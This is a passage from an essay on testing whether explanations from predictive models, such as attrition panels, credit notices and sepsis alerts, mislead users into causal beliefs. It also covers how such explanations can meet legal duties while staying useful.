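| Do absences make employees resign? | Cannot tell |
| Would fewer absences make this employee likelier to stay? | Cannot tell |

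Xuan and colleagues recommend including test questions that people can't answer from the explanation, with "cannot tell" as an option. The test also needs enough questions with definite answers, or a manager who always chose "cannot tell" would pass. Some managers will already believe that absences lead to resignations, so the employer should also put the last two questions to a similar group who see only the score. If managers who see the panel answer "yes" more often, the panel is probably encouraging the belief.

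Even this test could make a panel look safer than it is, because offering "cannot tell" as an answer reminds people that the panel has limits. The employer could also ask managers to divide a small budget between restricting sick leave, offering promotions and talking to the employee, which would be closer to the decision they will face at work.

Such tests are cheap to run with members of the public. Xuan and colleagues paid participants $6.10 each, or about $2,000 in total. Clinicians' time costs far more, but a hospital could test its alert on a few dozen clinicians before showing it to thousands. Testing doesn't fix a problem by itself, and a company under pressure to launch may ignore a bad result.

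### Would weaker claims still be useful, or legal?

Cautious wording can make an explanation useless if it is vague. "Late payments may be associated with your outcome" leaves an applicant unsure whether late payments affected the decision, and many readers would take it as causal anyway. "Our model gave you a lower score because your file shows late utility payments" is definite about the model while claiming less about the world. The applicant can use it to check her file or dispute a mistake.

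Both the US rules and the EU court's ruling call for companies to explain how they used the applicant's data, not what causes default. An explanation of that use therefore fits the legal duties better than a causal one would. A US notice can add that a factor may not cause default without becoming vague or inaccurate, as long as it still clearly names the factor the lender scored.

The objection is stronger in medicine, where clinicians want reasons they can act on. Surgeons and physicians accepted advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation as well as SHAP values. An alert can include medical reasons without attributing them to the model. For example, it could state that the model raised the sepsis score because of a low blood pressure reading, then add from the hospital's guidelines that sepsis can lower blood pressure and that staff should look for an infection. A clinician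 would have to write and update the guideline text, which could also make a false alarm more convincing.

A manager has no comparable guideline for keeping an employee. To avoid unsupported causal claims, the panel might show only that the employee resembles others who left, with a suggestion to ask why. Many vendors promise more than this, but a conversation could reveal that illness or an unbearable manager is behind the absences.
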